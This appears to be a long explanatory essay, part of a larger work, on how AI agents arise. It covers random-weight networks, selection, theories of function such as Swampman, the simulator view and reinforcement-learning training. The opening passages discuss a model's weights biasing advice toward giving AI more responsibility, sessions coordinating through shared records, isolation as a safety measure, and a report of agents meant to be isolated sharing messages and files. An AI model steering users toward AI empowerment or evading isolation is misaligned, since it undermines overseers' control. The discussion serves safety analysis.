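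A small preference in a model's weights can have a large total effect because it is the same in every session. Suppose a million organisations each ask a model whether to give an AI system more responsibility, and its advice would otherwise lead half of them to agree. If the model's disposition raises the probability of agreement from 50% to 51%, about 10,000 more will agree. Random variation between independent decisions would typically change the total by only about 500. Small preferences that differed randomly from session to session would largely cancel out.

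Monroe's point about counters is a good objection to the idea that each session acts to get a reward later, but it doesn't answer Demski's story, in which the disposition concerns the world and not the system's own future. A thermostat doesn't need to benefit from a warm room to keep it warm. If each session also has information about how widely people use the system, it can adjust its advice to the current situation, much as the feedback controller adjusts to a push. This works for goals that sessions can advance independently. If one session had to finish a plan that another secretly began, they would need a record both could use. Monroe also suggested using models from different training lineages, which would help to the extent that their dispositions differed.

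Demski gave two further reasons to doubt that systems would stay stateless. People would want assistants that remember earlier conversations, so companies would build them. Even a model with no memory could also search the internet and find reports of what it had done, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot could. He also hesitated to call a stateless system generally intelligent, because it would lack memory and the other human abilities that depend on it.

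Each man accepted some of the other's points. Demski said he mostly accepted, at about 75%, that commercial systems would avoid accumulating state more than he had expected. He noted that Microsoft had limited the length of Bing's conversations, and he agreed that having little state makes safety easier to test. Monroe accepted that an assistant could receive a log of earlier conversations, provided that people could read the log and the weights stayed fixed. He also agreed that the outside world accumulates state in response to an AI system. To address this, he proposed having separate systems check each other's work. One might design a building, another inspect the plans and a third construct it, with the inspector cut off from any changing source of information.

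Developers have since added memory because it is useful, as Demski predicted. OpenAI gave ChatGPT memory across conversations in 2024, and coding agents now resume long projects from files. This memory is closer to what Monroe described, since the typical agent carries text forward while its weights stay fixed. But people can't read everything that passes between calls, because OpenAI's settings for ARC-AGI-3 also preserve the model's private reasoning. Demski's claim that general intelligence needs state is convincing for a whole system that must learn from its own actions, but the model inside that system can still be stateless.

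Monroe's proposal also depends on keeping systems isolated from one another. In August 2026, METR reported that AI agents meant to be isolated had shared messages and files. Developers who rely on closed sessions for safety therefore need to check that the sessions are actually closed.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different safeguard in 2025, a non-agentic system they call "Scientist AI". It would build theories to explain its observations and answer questions with probabilities, instead of acting in the world. They want it to have no persistent goals that could drive actions or long-term plans. A question-answering system could meet this requirement even if it stored every scientific paper ever written. Deleting a model's transcripts would not be enough to meet it, because a goal could remain in the weights. The safeguard therefore has to apply to what training puts into the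 model as well as to what the loop carries between calls.

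## Must an agent have been trained, selected or designed?

An agent can arise without training, selection or design, but a capable one almost never does. Most ways of choosing actions don't work, so some process has to find one that does. Some philosophers make a stronger claim, that nothing can have a goal unless it has the right kind of history. On their view, an accidental duplicate of a trained agent would behave exactly like the original but have no goals. Experiments with random networks can measure how often chance produces an agent, but they can't settle the philosophers' claim, which depends on what it means to have a goal.

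### Counting the wrong tables

Suppose a system can face ten situations and has four possible actions, only one of which is right in each situation. A table that lists one action per situation is a complete memoryless policy. There are 4^10 = 1,048,576 such tables, and only one is right in every situation, so filling in a table at random succeeds about once in a million attempts.

A *bit* of selection halves the number of remaining possibilities, so it takes 20 bits to get from 1,048,576 tables to one. An engineer who knows the right actions can supply these bits by writing those actions into the table. A tester can supply them by making random tables and keeping the best, but this is slow, because picking the best of *N* tables supplies at most log₂ *N* bits, or about ten for a thousand tables.

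Harder tasks need many more bits. With 100 situations, the figure is 200 bits, and only about one table in 10^60 is right in all of them. The figure is lower if the task allows some errors. If the system has to be right in at least eight of the ten situations, 436 tables are good enough, which is about one in 2,400, or about 11 bits.

Calling the table in a loop doesn't supply any of these bits, because a wrong entry produces the same wrong action every time its situation comes up. Memory doesn't supply them either. It lets a policy respond differently to different histories, but it doesn't determine which responses are good. With one bit of memory, the table has 20 entries, one for each combination of situation and memory state. The first time the system meets a situation, it uses an entry it hasn't used before, which has a one in four chance of being right. The chance of being right in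 all ten situations is still at most one in 4^10. If the system later meets every situation in the other memory state too, all 20 entries have to be right, and the odds fall to about one in a trillion.

A loop can supply the bits if it also checks results. Suppose it tries the four actions in random order in each situation and records the one that works. This takes 2.5 tries per situation on average, so the loop completes the table correctly after about 25 tries, compared with a million for guessing whole tables. But the bits come from the checks, and such a loop is training the system.

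The argument assumes that every table is equally likely, which is the kind of assumption Chapman attacked in his reply to Ginsberg. Real mechanisms favour some policies over others. A machine that can only repeat one of the four actions has four possible policies, so if the task requires the same action everywhere, such a machine, chosen at random, succeeds a quarter of the time. The probability of getting a working agent by chance therefore depends on what kind of system we generate at random.

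### Networks with random weights

Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, measured this for small neural networks on five standard control tasks. They generated 10,000 networks of each design by drawing every weight at random, and ran each network 20 times without training. The largest design had two layers of four units each between its inputs and outputs. The table shows the best average score that any network achieved. Higher scores are better. The scores needed to solve each task come from public leaderboards.

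| Task | Score needed | Best random network |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole: keep a pole balanced on a cart | 195 | 200 |
| MountainCarContinuous: rock a weak car out of a valley | 90 | 96.1 |
| MountainCar: the same, with three fixed actions | −110 | −120.2 |
| Acrobot: swing a two-part arm up to a given height | −60 | −72.8 |
| Pendulum: swing a pendulum up and hold it there | −140 | −635.3 |

More than 3% of the simplest networks solved CartPole. At that rate, finding one takes about 33 guesses on average, and a hundred guesses will include at least one solution 95% of the time. The task therefore needs only about five bits of selection. Oller and colleagues conclude that CartPole is trivial as a test of learning methods.

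CartPole is easy because of the form of the network as well as the task. The simplest network takes four readings (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn), computes a weighted sum of them for each direction, and pushes in the direction with the larger sum. Many sets of weights make it push in the direction the pole is falling. A table that divided each reading into ten ranges would have 10,000 entries, and a random table would push left and right with no pattern. The people who chose the readings and the form of the network had already excluded nearly all the bad policies.

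On the other tasks, guessing did much worse. Fewer than one in a thousand of the largest networks solved MountainCarContinuous, and no network came close to solving Pendulum.

It also matters whether somebody chose the network from a set of candidates. If an engineer generates a single network and it happens to balance the pole, nobody has trained or selected it. If she generates 10,000 and keeps the best, she has supplied up to 13 bits of selection. Oller and colleagues point out that random search uses no memory of earlier guesses to choose the next one, but does keep track of the best network so far.

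In more recent work on simulated robot arms, guessing quickly failed as tasks got harder. Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, tested 10,000 random networks on reaching for a target. When the arm had one joint and the reward increased as it got closer, some networks did nearly perfectly in individual runs, probably because the arm happened to start near the target, but none came near the maximum on average. With two joints and a reward only for reaching the target, the random networks failed wherever the arm started. A standard learning method, combined with a technique for learning from failed attempts, could solve this task.

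### Selection without training the weights

Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, produced networks that could act without trained weights. They took inspiration from animals such as ducks, which can swim and feed themselves shortly after hatching. They began with very sparse networks and gave all the connections in a network the same weight. They tested each network with six values of this weight, ranked the networks by performance and simplicity, and made small random changes to the best ones by adding a unit, adding a connection or altering how a unit responded to its input. Repeating this process produced wiring that worked across a range of shared weights.

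One of their tasks is a harder version of CartPole, in which the pole starts out hanging down. The average scores were:

| Weights | Evolved wiring | Conventional wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Each drawn at random separately | 57 | 21 |
| One random value for all connections | 515 | 7 |
| Best single value for all connections | 723 | 8 |
| Each tuned separately | 932 | 918 |

When all connections shared one random weight, the evolved network scored over 70 times as much as the conventional one. But thousands of comparisons had shaped its wiring, so selection had acted on the connections instead of the weights. The network also failed when each connection had its own random weight, because the wiring relied on the weights being consistent, especially in sign.

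*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes another way to do this. The researchers gave every connection its own fixed random weight, trained a score for each connection, and used only the connections with the highest scores. Because training chose the connections, the working network is not random even though its weights are. A network with 1,000 connections has 2^1000 possible subsets of them, so the choice of subset can supply up to 1,000 bits of information.

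Random guessing can work for much larger networks if they have already been trained. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made thousands of small random changes to the weights of language models trained to predict text. They scored each altered model on example problems, kept the best (usually 50) and had these vote on the answers. This did about as well as established training methods on many tasks. On untrained networks, performance stayed near zero at every size. The method works because earlier training has already done most of the selection, and keeping the best 50 of 5,000 adds only about seven bits of selection for each model kept.

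Even the seven bits may not be information about weights. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the model's weights unchanged and created versions of it by giving each a fixed random preference for some tokens over others. After the same selection and voting, accuracy on one set of mathematics problems rose from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for altered weights with the same number of guesses. With strong models, voting on ordinary random samples did about as well as altering the weights, even without selection. Weaker models still needed selection to remove the bad versions. Helpful random changes also don't turn up near every trained model. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a search of 300 random changes per model found improved versions of 12 out of 18 models on a test of school mathematics.

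### Planners that nobody trained

Design can replace training completely. Engineers have used one type of planner, the *model-predictive controller*, in oil refineries since the 1970s. Like the memoryless program that finds a shortest plan from each new state, it replans at every step and carries out only the first action of each plan. It uses a mathematical model to predict the results of different sequences of actions over the next few steps, and chooses the sequence that scores best, for example the one with the smallest total distance from a target temperature.

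If the controller has four actions and looks five steps ahead, there are 4^5 = 1,024 sequences to compare, though real controllers usually use faster methods than checking each one. If an operator changes the target, the controller immediately steers toward the new one without retraining. Like simpler feedback controllers, it can also recover from disturbances that its designers never listed, provided the model still describes the plant well enough.

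A system like this shows that an agent doesn't have to be trained, but it was still designed. Its designers supplied the model, the objective and the search method. They might also have tested and revised the program, but a correct model and method would work the first time.

Planners also show that handling more situations doesn't always require more selection. A table for a million situations with four actions needs two million bits, while a planner's program can be the same length for a million situations as for ten. Two million bits is therefore an upper limit, and the amount of selection needed depends on the shortest description of something that works. This makes a planner more likely than a table to arise by chance, but still extremely unlikely. Even if a planner fitted into 1,000 bits, about as much as a line or two of text, random bits would produce it once in about 10^301 attempts.

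Design is selection too, in the sense that engineers learned their trade by trial and error and evolution produced engineers. But if every influence on a designer counts as training the thing designed, the claim that agents need training no longer excludes anything. A more useful requirement is that some process must connect what a system does with what would work. An engineer can use their knowledge to make that connection before the system first runs.

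### Sorting rules and frog cells

The biologist Michael Levin and his colleagues argue that some abilities appear without anyone having selected or programmed them. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) built a simple computer model from methods for sorting a list of numbers. A normal sorting program controls the whole list, but in their model each number is a "cell" that follows its own rule. In their version of *bubble sort*, for example, a cell swaps places with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. They also froze some cells, which then stayed in place even when the rule called for a move.

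The cells sorted themselves, and with frozen cells present they made fewer errors than the normal programs. Zhang and colleagues also report "delayed gratification", meaning that the list sometimes became less sorted before it became more sorted. They measured this by how far the gain after each setback exceeded the setback. For bubble sort, the average rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three. The rise was smaller for a second method, insertion sort, and a third, selection sort, showed no clear trend. The researchers see the rises as evidence that the cells take detours around obstacles, though the rules contain no step for doing so.

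Whether the cells ever go backwards depends on how we measure progress. Zhang and colleagues counted how many cells were in the right order relative to the cell before them. In the list 2, 4, 1, 3, two neighbouring pairs are in order (2, 4 and 1, 3). Swapping the 4 and the 1 gives 2, 1, 4, 3, with only one such pair in order, so the swap looks like a setback. But if we count every pair in the wrong order, neighbours or not, the total falls from three to two. Swapping two neighbours in the wrong order always reduces this total by exactly one. Bubble sort and insertion sort make only such swaps, so on this measure they never go backwards, with or without frozen cells. Frozen cells change the route, but they don't require the cells to accept a loss now for a gain later.

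Surprisingly, the researchers also found that when they mixed cells following different methods, cells following the same method clustered together during sorting. The clustering measure peaked at 0.72 when bubble and selection sort were mixed, compared with 0.65 in control runs where both labels stood for the same method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this could happen without any attraction between similar cells, because selection sort needs fewer than half as many swaps as bubble sort, so its cells reach their places sooner.

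In the internet forum discussion *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim objected that making each number act for itself creates a different algorithm from the one programmers know. That is a reasonable objection to calling these behaviors hidden abilities of familiar programs, but it doesn't explain everything, because the normal versions also showed delayed gratification on the researchers' measure. More importantly, people wrote every rule in the experiment to sort numbers, so the goal of a sorted list came from the designers, even though the clustering was an unplanned side effect.

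Xenobots, tiny clumps of living frog cells, are a harder case. Selection shaped the first ones, which Levin and colleagues reported in 2020. A computer evolved body shapes in simulation, and the researchers built the best. In 2021, they reported xenobots that formed from embryonic frog tissue without a designed shape. These swam using moving hairs called cilia and healed after injury. Swimming xenobots could also push loose cells into piles, some of which became new xenobots.

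No earlier generation of xenobots had survived because it could swim or make piles. But evolution had selected the frog cells they are made of for sticking together, repairing wounds and beating their cilia, which move fluid over the skin of a normal embryo. The combination of these abilities in a xenobot is new. The piles aren't clear evidence of a new goal, since a moving body will push sticky cells together whether or not it has one. It would be better evidence if xenobots changed course to keep making piles when somebody moved the loose cells.

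*Biological agency*, an article in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, criticises the view that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain why organisms pursue goals. It argues that feedback mechanisms that evolved through natural selection explain this better, and that there's no evidence that treating agency as a separate phenomenon would help experimental research. This is a good reason not to treat xenobots as evidence that goals can arise without a source. But it doesn't follow that evolution selected everything an organism can do, and the way xenobots gather cells into piles is a plausible example of something it didn't select.

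### What selection tends to produce

If most capable agents come from selection, we might be able to predict what they are like by studying what selection rewards. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed this as a research programme in 2021. He uses *selection theorem* to mean a result about what kind of internal structure a process such as evolution, training or market competition will favour across a wide range of environments. The structure might be a separate model of the world or a particular way of representing goals.

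A standard result about gambling shows how such a theorem can work. Suppose many gamblers repeatedly bet at even odds on a coin that they win on 60% of throws. Each always bets the same fraction *f* of their money. A win multiplies their money by 1 + *f* and a loss by 1 − *f*, so over many bets the typical growth per bet is a factor of

(1 + *f*)^0.6 × (1 − *f*)^0.4

Money grows fastest at *f* = 0.2, by about 2% per bet. Somebody who bets half each time typically loses about 3% per bet, and somebody who bets everything goes broke at the first loss. After enough bets, those who bet a fifth will have nearly all the money. They act as if they wanted to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, even if they chose their fractions at random.

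The theorem explains why we would expect to meet gamblers who bet a fifth, but a newcomer who picks a fifth by luck has the same growth rate as a survivor of many rounds. Similarly, the theorems of Nayebi and of Richens and colleagues infer what an agent must contain from how well it performs. Selection explains why agents that perform well are common, but the theorems would also apply to a network that performed well by accident.

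Selection also doesn't always push towards stronger agency. *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar, 2023) compares selection theorems to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop similar features. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both need to swim fast without wasting energy, but invertebrates in the same waters don't develop that shape, so the result depends on the starting point. Agency also appears in many animals, but to predict what most animals will do, we need to know their habits and limitations as well as their goals. Kulveit and Hadshar tentatively suggest that this is because processing information takes resources, and more coherent behaviour often doesn't bring enough benefit to justify using them.

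### Swampman and the argument from history

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys his body as he stands nearby, and by pure coincidence turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy articles. Davidson argued that Swampman doesn't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and doesn't mean anything by the word "house", because he never learned it from houses. Davidson was discussing thought and meaning, which he believed depend on a person's past contact with the world.

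Ruth Millikan's theory extends the argument to purposes. A thing's *proper function*, in her account, is roughly what earlier things of its kind did that explains why it exists now. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, so only pumping is the heart's proper function. Swampman's heart has no ancestors, so it has no proper function, however well it pumps. Millikan accepted that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs or intentions either, since she explains those through proper functions.

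The main advantage of Millikan's theory is that it explains how something can fail at its function. A deformed heart that has never pumped blood still has the function of pumping it, and is defective because it can't. If a heart's function were whatever it does now, it could never malfunction. The theory also covers goals that no ancestor had, such as visiting the moon. Evolution selected the mechanisms with which people form and pursue new desires, and Millikan derives the purpose of a new desire from those mechanisms.

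A common objection is that people can identify functions without knowing any history. William Harvey worked out in the seventeenth century that the heart pumps blood, long before anyone knew about natural selection. Millikan can reply that people also recognised water before they knew its chemical composition, and that her theory is about what functions are, not how people detect them. A more difficult problem is the first useful mutation of its kind. If a fish is born with a new light-sensitive patch, the patch has no function on her theory until it has helped to explain why later patches exist, even though it already helps the fish avoid predators.

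Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* focuses on present behaviour. Taking this stance towards a system means assuming that it has the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicting that it will act rationally on them. Dennett held that if this reliably predicts a wide range of the system's behaviour, the system really has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. Swampman's friends could predict that he would go home when it rained, so by this standard he would have beliefs and desires from the start. Dennett himself dismissed the example as too improbable to teach us much.

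Dennett thought that some questions about a machine's purpose, such as what counts as a mistake, depend on the job people have given it, and that nothing further inside the machine could settle them. He described a drinks machine built to accept American quarters and then shipped to Panama, where a local coin sets off the same mechanism. Accepting that coin would be a mistake in America, but in Panama it is what the owner wants. Critics of Dennett's approach can point to Block's lookup table, which would count as having beliefs and desires because its behaviour is so easy to predict in those terms.

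Other accounts base functions on how a system is organised now. Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole. Swampman's heart contributes to his circulation, so it has a function immediately. This condition is very easy to meet, since even the noise a heart makes contributes to a doctor's ability to diagnose a patient. In 2009, Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno proposed a stricter condition, that a part has a function if it helps to maintain an organisation that in turn maintains the part. Swampman's heart also meets this condition, because it keeps his body alive and his body keeps it alive, but the noise doesn't.

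### Two identical networks

Suppose two CartPole networks have the same eight weights, but one was trained and the other's weights were generated at random. An exact match would be a remarkable coincidence, but a random network that can balance the pole would not be, since more than 3% of the simplest ones can. Oller and colleagues therefore generated hundreds of networks that, like Swampman, arose by chance, and that could balance the pole before anyone tested them.

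| What having a goal or function requires | Trained network | Chance network |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that tend to bring about an outcome | yes | yes |
| A history of selection (Millikan) | yes | no |
| Behaviour that goals help to predict (Dennett) | yes | yes |
| A contribution to a capacity of the whole (Cummins) | yes | yes |
| Helping to maintain itself (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno) | no | no |

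Training counts as a history of selection if we extend Millikan's theory to learning, because the weights' present values result partly from how earlier values performed. By the criterion in the last row, neither network has a function of its own, because neither keeps its computer running, although both could have functions as parts of a larger system that maintained itself.

The disagreement is clearest when the networks fail. Suppose both let the pole fall whenever the cart starts near the end of its track. On Millikan's account, the trained network has failed to do what it is for, while the chance network has only behaved in a way we might not like. Yet both have the same weights and make the same movements, and further training would change them in the same way. Anyone who knows the networks are identical can ignore their origins when predicting what either will do next.

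In practice, we rarely have an exact duplicate to compare, and a system's history is useful evidence about how it would behave in untested situations. But even a full training history may not show which goal a system has. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described agents trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end. The training rewards were equally consistent with getting the coin and reaching the end, so the researchers had to move the coin to find out which goal the agents pursued.

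The chance network can also acquire a history. If an engineer sees it balance the pole and makes a thousand copies for that reason, the copies exist because of what the original did. On Millikan's account, their function is now to balance poles, even though their weights are the same as the original's.

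## Does learning to predict text count as training to act?

Learning to predict text counts partly as training to act, because people wrote much of that text while pursuing goals or describing how they did so. Predicting what a competent person does next requires some of the same skill as doing it, so a model with no other training can act in a simple loop. But this training doesn't reward the model for achieving results. Further training on multi-step tasks makes models better at finishing them, mainly when they have enough time to recover from mistakes.

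### What each kind of training rewards

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model predicts each next token of existing text. The training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and calculates a penalty, called the *loss*:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

The loss is 0.69 if the model assigned the actual token a probability of 50%, and 3.0 if it assigned 5%. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Because the text already exists, the model's predictions have no effect on what comes next, so this process doesn't reward the model for steering a story towards an ending that is easier to predict.

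In *reinforcement learning* on multi-step tasks, the model's output does affect what comes next. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. In each attempt at a task, called an *episode*, the model acts in a loop until it finishes or reaches a limit on turns. A program then checks the result. In the simplest version, this check gives the only score, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

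A common method called GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. With success scored as 1 and failure as 0, two successes in eight attempts give an average of 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. The program then changes the model's weights to make the text from successful attempts more probable and the text from failed ones less probable. It doesn't identify which actions led to success, so a wasted move in a successful attempt becomes more probable too. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task, so this kind of training depends on the model already succeeding occasionally.

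### The simulator view

*Simulators* (2022), an essay from the AI alignment company Conjecture, argues that a model trained only to predict text has no overall goal but can produce goal-directed behaviour when a prompt calls for it. The essay compares the model to the laws of physics, which apply equally to a rock and to a person climbing a hill, without favouring the climber's goal. Similarly, the same weights can continue a villain's speech or the hero's reply. The essay calls the model a *simulator* and the characters it produces *simulacra*. In one example, a prompt describes a smuggler who has to move radioactive material across several borders, and the model works out whom to bribe and how to get a visa. Given a different prompt, the same model could have produced a customs officer trying to stop him.

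Chess transcripts are a simpler case. A model that predicts both players' moves well has to produce good moves for White and then good moves for Black. It can play to win for either side but has no preference between them. The essay adds that a predictor can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill up to its own limit. Given a game between beginners, a perfect predictor would predict their blunders. A model can therefore have an ability that doesn't show in its actions unless the prompt suggests that someone competent is acting.

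The opposing view is that text written by agents already trains a model to act. In a forum thread, for example, a programmer tries a repair, reads the error message and tries something else. To predict the second attempt well, a model has to learn which repairs suit which errors. Engineers train robots the same way in *imitation learning*. They record an expert's observations and actions and adjust a policy to make those actions more probable, and the loss can be exactly the formula above. On this view, pretraining is imitation learning on a huge number of tasks, mixed with a lot of text that records no actions.

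These views are easier to reconcile than they appear. In its essay, Conjecture accepts that predicting the next token sometimes means predicting an agent's behaviour, and that the resulting characters can plan and test hypotheses. Its main point is that the people who wrote the text had conflicting goals, so a model that learns to predict them all need not adopt any of their goals. This is convincing for a model that has only been pretrained. It applies less well to a chatbot whose developers then trained it to be helpful in every conversation, because that training can leave a consistent disposition in the weights.

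Text is also an incomplete record of acting, because writers often leave out what they saw and which attempts failed. An imitator learns mostly from situations that competent people got into, but it has to act in situations created by its own mistakes.

### Early agents built by prompting

In 2022, researchers began testing whether pretrained models could act without further training. Wenlong Huang and colleagues asked models to break household tasks, such as making breakfast, into steps. Large models produced sensible plans, but the steps often didn't match the actions available in a simulated home.

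Later that year, Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a prompt that alternates written reasoning with actions and their results. With only one or two worked examples in the prompt, a language model beat systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on a text-based household game and by 10 points on a simulated shopping site. Google had trained the main model, PaLM, only to predict text. The results show that a model can do fairly well at a task without being trained on it. They don't show that prediction is better preparation than practice, because PaLM was far larger than the systems it beat.

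In 2023, the Reflexion system had a model write a note about each failed attempt and read it before trying again. Voyager used GPT-4 to play Minecraft by writing small programs and saving the ones that worked. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) groups these with other early systems that relied on written reflection or search instead of changing the weights. The open-source program Auto-GPT ran GPT-4 in a loop to pursue a user's goal, and users found that it often repeated itself or lost track of the task. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 further on human feedback, so the systems that used it did not test prediction alone.

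### The same model before and after training

Agents have improved since then partly because models are larger and the software around them is better. To isolate the effect of training on agent tasks, researchers have to compare the same model in the same loop before and after that training. Zhu and colleagues did this with open-weight Qwen3 models on four kinds of task: FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes; DeepCoder-MT, writing code over several turns; BFCL, using software tools; and InterCode-SQL, querying databases. The table shows the percentage of each kind that the 8-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts, before and after training with GRPO.

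| Task (full turn limit) | Full limit, before | Full limit, after | Quarter of limit, before | Quarter of limit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 58.5 | 78.0 | 34.0 | 31.9 |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 56.8 | 66.5 | 42.8 | 31.5 |
| BFCL (24) | 37.8 | 45.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 40.8 | 49.4 | 29.8 | 27.0 |

With the full number of turns, training raised the success rate by 7 to 20 percentage points. With a quarter of the turns, the trained model did worse on all four tasks. The model also scored high enough before this training to show that its earlier training had already given it much of the ability it needed.

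The researchers then placed a smaller Qwen3 model in the same situations before and after training and compared its next actions. In FrozenLake, they could calculate the exact value of every move by working backwards from the end, as in the five-cell corridor. The model chose a better action after training than before in only 42.8% of FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of coding ones. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just beforehand, those figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. Training also made the model more likely to succeed after such an error, raising its success rate from 38.6% to 51.3% in FrozenLake and from 22.9% to 38.5% in coding.

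This is roughly what we would expect if text contains too few examples of recovering from mistakes like the model's own. In reinforcement learning, the model's mistakes determine many of the situations it is trained on. But the evidence doesn't establish that explanation, because the researchers didn't vary the text the model was trained on.

The weakness with few turns comes from the reward. An ordinary episode gets the same reward whether it succeeds early or on the last turn, so training doesn't favor solving the task sooner. Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit during training and told the model what it was. The larger model then solved 40.8% of FrozenLake tasks when allowed a quarter of the turns, compared with 31.9% after ordinary training, and also did slightly better with the full number.

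### One attempt or many

A higher success rate could mean that a model has gained an ability or that it uses an old one more reliably. To tell these apart, researchers compare success in one attempt with success in many. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%. But with 64 attempts per problem, the original model is almost certain to solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

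Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and questions about images. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better in one attempt, but the models they started from overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its reinforcement-trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning.

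With enough attempts, a model might get the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers on the hardest problems the models had solved. On one test, the original model had solved 25 problems on which it was right less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them at least one solution had sound reasoning. They also found that *distillation*, which trains a model to predict reasoning written by a stronger model, did let it solve more problems than before.

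Their models answered each question in one go, without tools or feedback, and they suggested that interaction with an environment might change the result. Zhai and colleagues tested this with an instruction-trained Qwen2.5 model of 7 billion parameters that could search a small set of paragraphs. Some questions required two linked searches, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality. They trained one copy of the model by reinforcement learning on 200 questions. They trained another to imitate 200 expert transcripts for the same questions, using the same kind of loss as pretraining.

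| Number solved out of 100, in up to 64 attempts | Original | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two linked searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Given 64 attempts at each linked question, the copy trained by reinforcement learning solved five that the original did not and failed one that the original solved. Zhai and colleagues call this a real expansion of what the agent can do. That is a strong conclusion to draw from six questions, since six tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 22% of the time. Failing all 64 attempts also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a question, because a model with a 1% chance per attempt would fail them all more often than not. With one attempt per question, the original did slightly better, at 36.3% to 33.5%.

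The comparison between the two trained copies is clearer. The copy trained with reinforcement learning could solve nine linked questions that the copy trained by imitation could not, while the reverse was true of one question. Learning to predict an expert's transcript therefore prepared the model less well here, even though both copies trained on the same questions. But the researchers had built the transcripts from an answer key, so they lacked the variety of real people's work. After imitation, the model tried an average of 15 different sequences of searches per question, down from 40. This result is stronger evidence against imitating a small, uniform set of examples than against pretraining on a huge, varied one.

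### New abilities and better odds

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, 2026) object that a fall in pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. Training programs often sample eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, the model's success rate is probably around 1 in 8, which makes its pass@256 almost exactly 100%. More practice on the problem can't improve that figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied and reduce its chances on other problems. This reasoning is approximate, because a model with a 0.5% success rate will occasionally get one of its eight answers right, and its pass@256 is 72%.

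In their experiment, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the problems raised single-attempt success only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more went from solvable to unsolved. Some problems would switch in each direction by chance even without training. A better test was to train only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts. This raised pass@256 on difficult problems above the original model's, so at least part of the fall in ordinary training comes from which problems the model practices on.

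What a model learned in pretraining also matters. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues showed this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits (*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, 2026). They pretrained it on data where some digits were common and others rare, then continued with reinforcement learning. The network became able to classify a narrower range of images when given several attempts, which didn't happen to a network that began with random weights. Training on the rare digits helped at first, but eventually the network forgot the common ones. Nguyen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can therefore extend a language model's abilities in unfamiliar areas, but that forgetting can hide the gains in areas that pretraining covered well.

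The distinction between creating an ability and making it reliable is also less clear in long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, too rarely for any realistic test to detect. If training raises its success at each step to 90%, it will complete the task about 12% of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but for anyone using the model, completing the task is a new ability.

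Agent training seems to work somewhat like this. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning shifted their model towards strategies it already had, though they also claim it expanded what the model could do. Zhu and colleagues found that the original model gave fairly normal probabilities to the trained model's individual actions, but far lower probabilities to its complete successful episodes than the trained model did. Where models do gain new abilities, *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) attributes the gains to search, interaction or new information that reinforcement learning uses, and not to the reward alone. That fits GRPO, the method described earlier, which has nothing to reinforce until some attempt succeeds.

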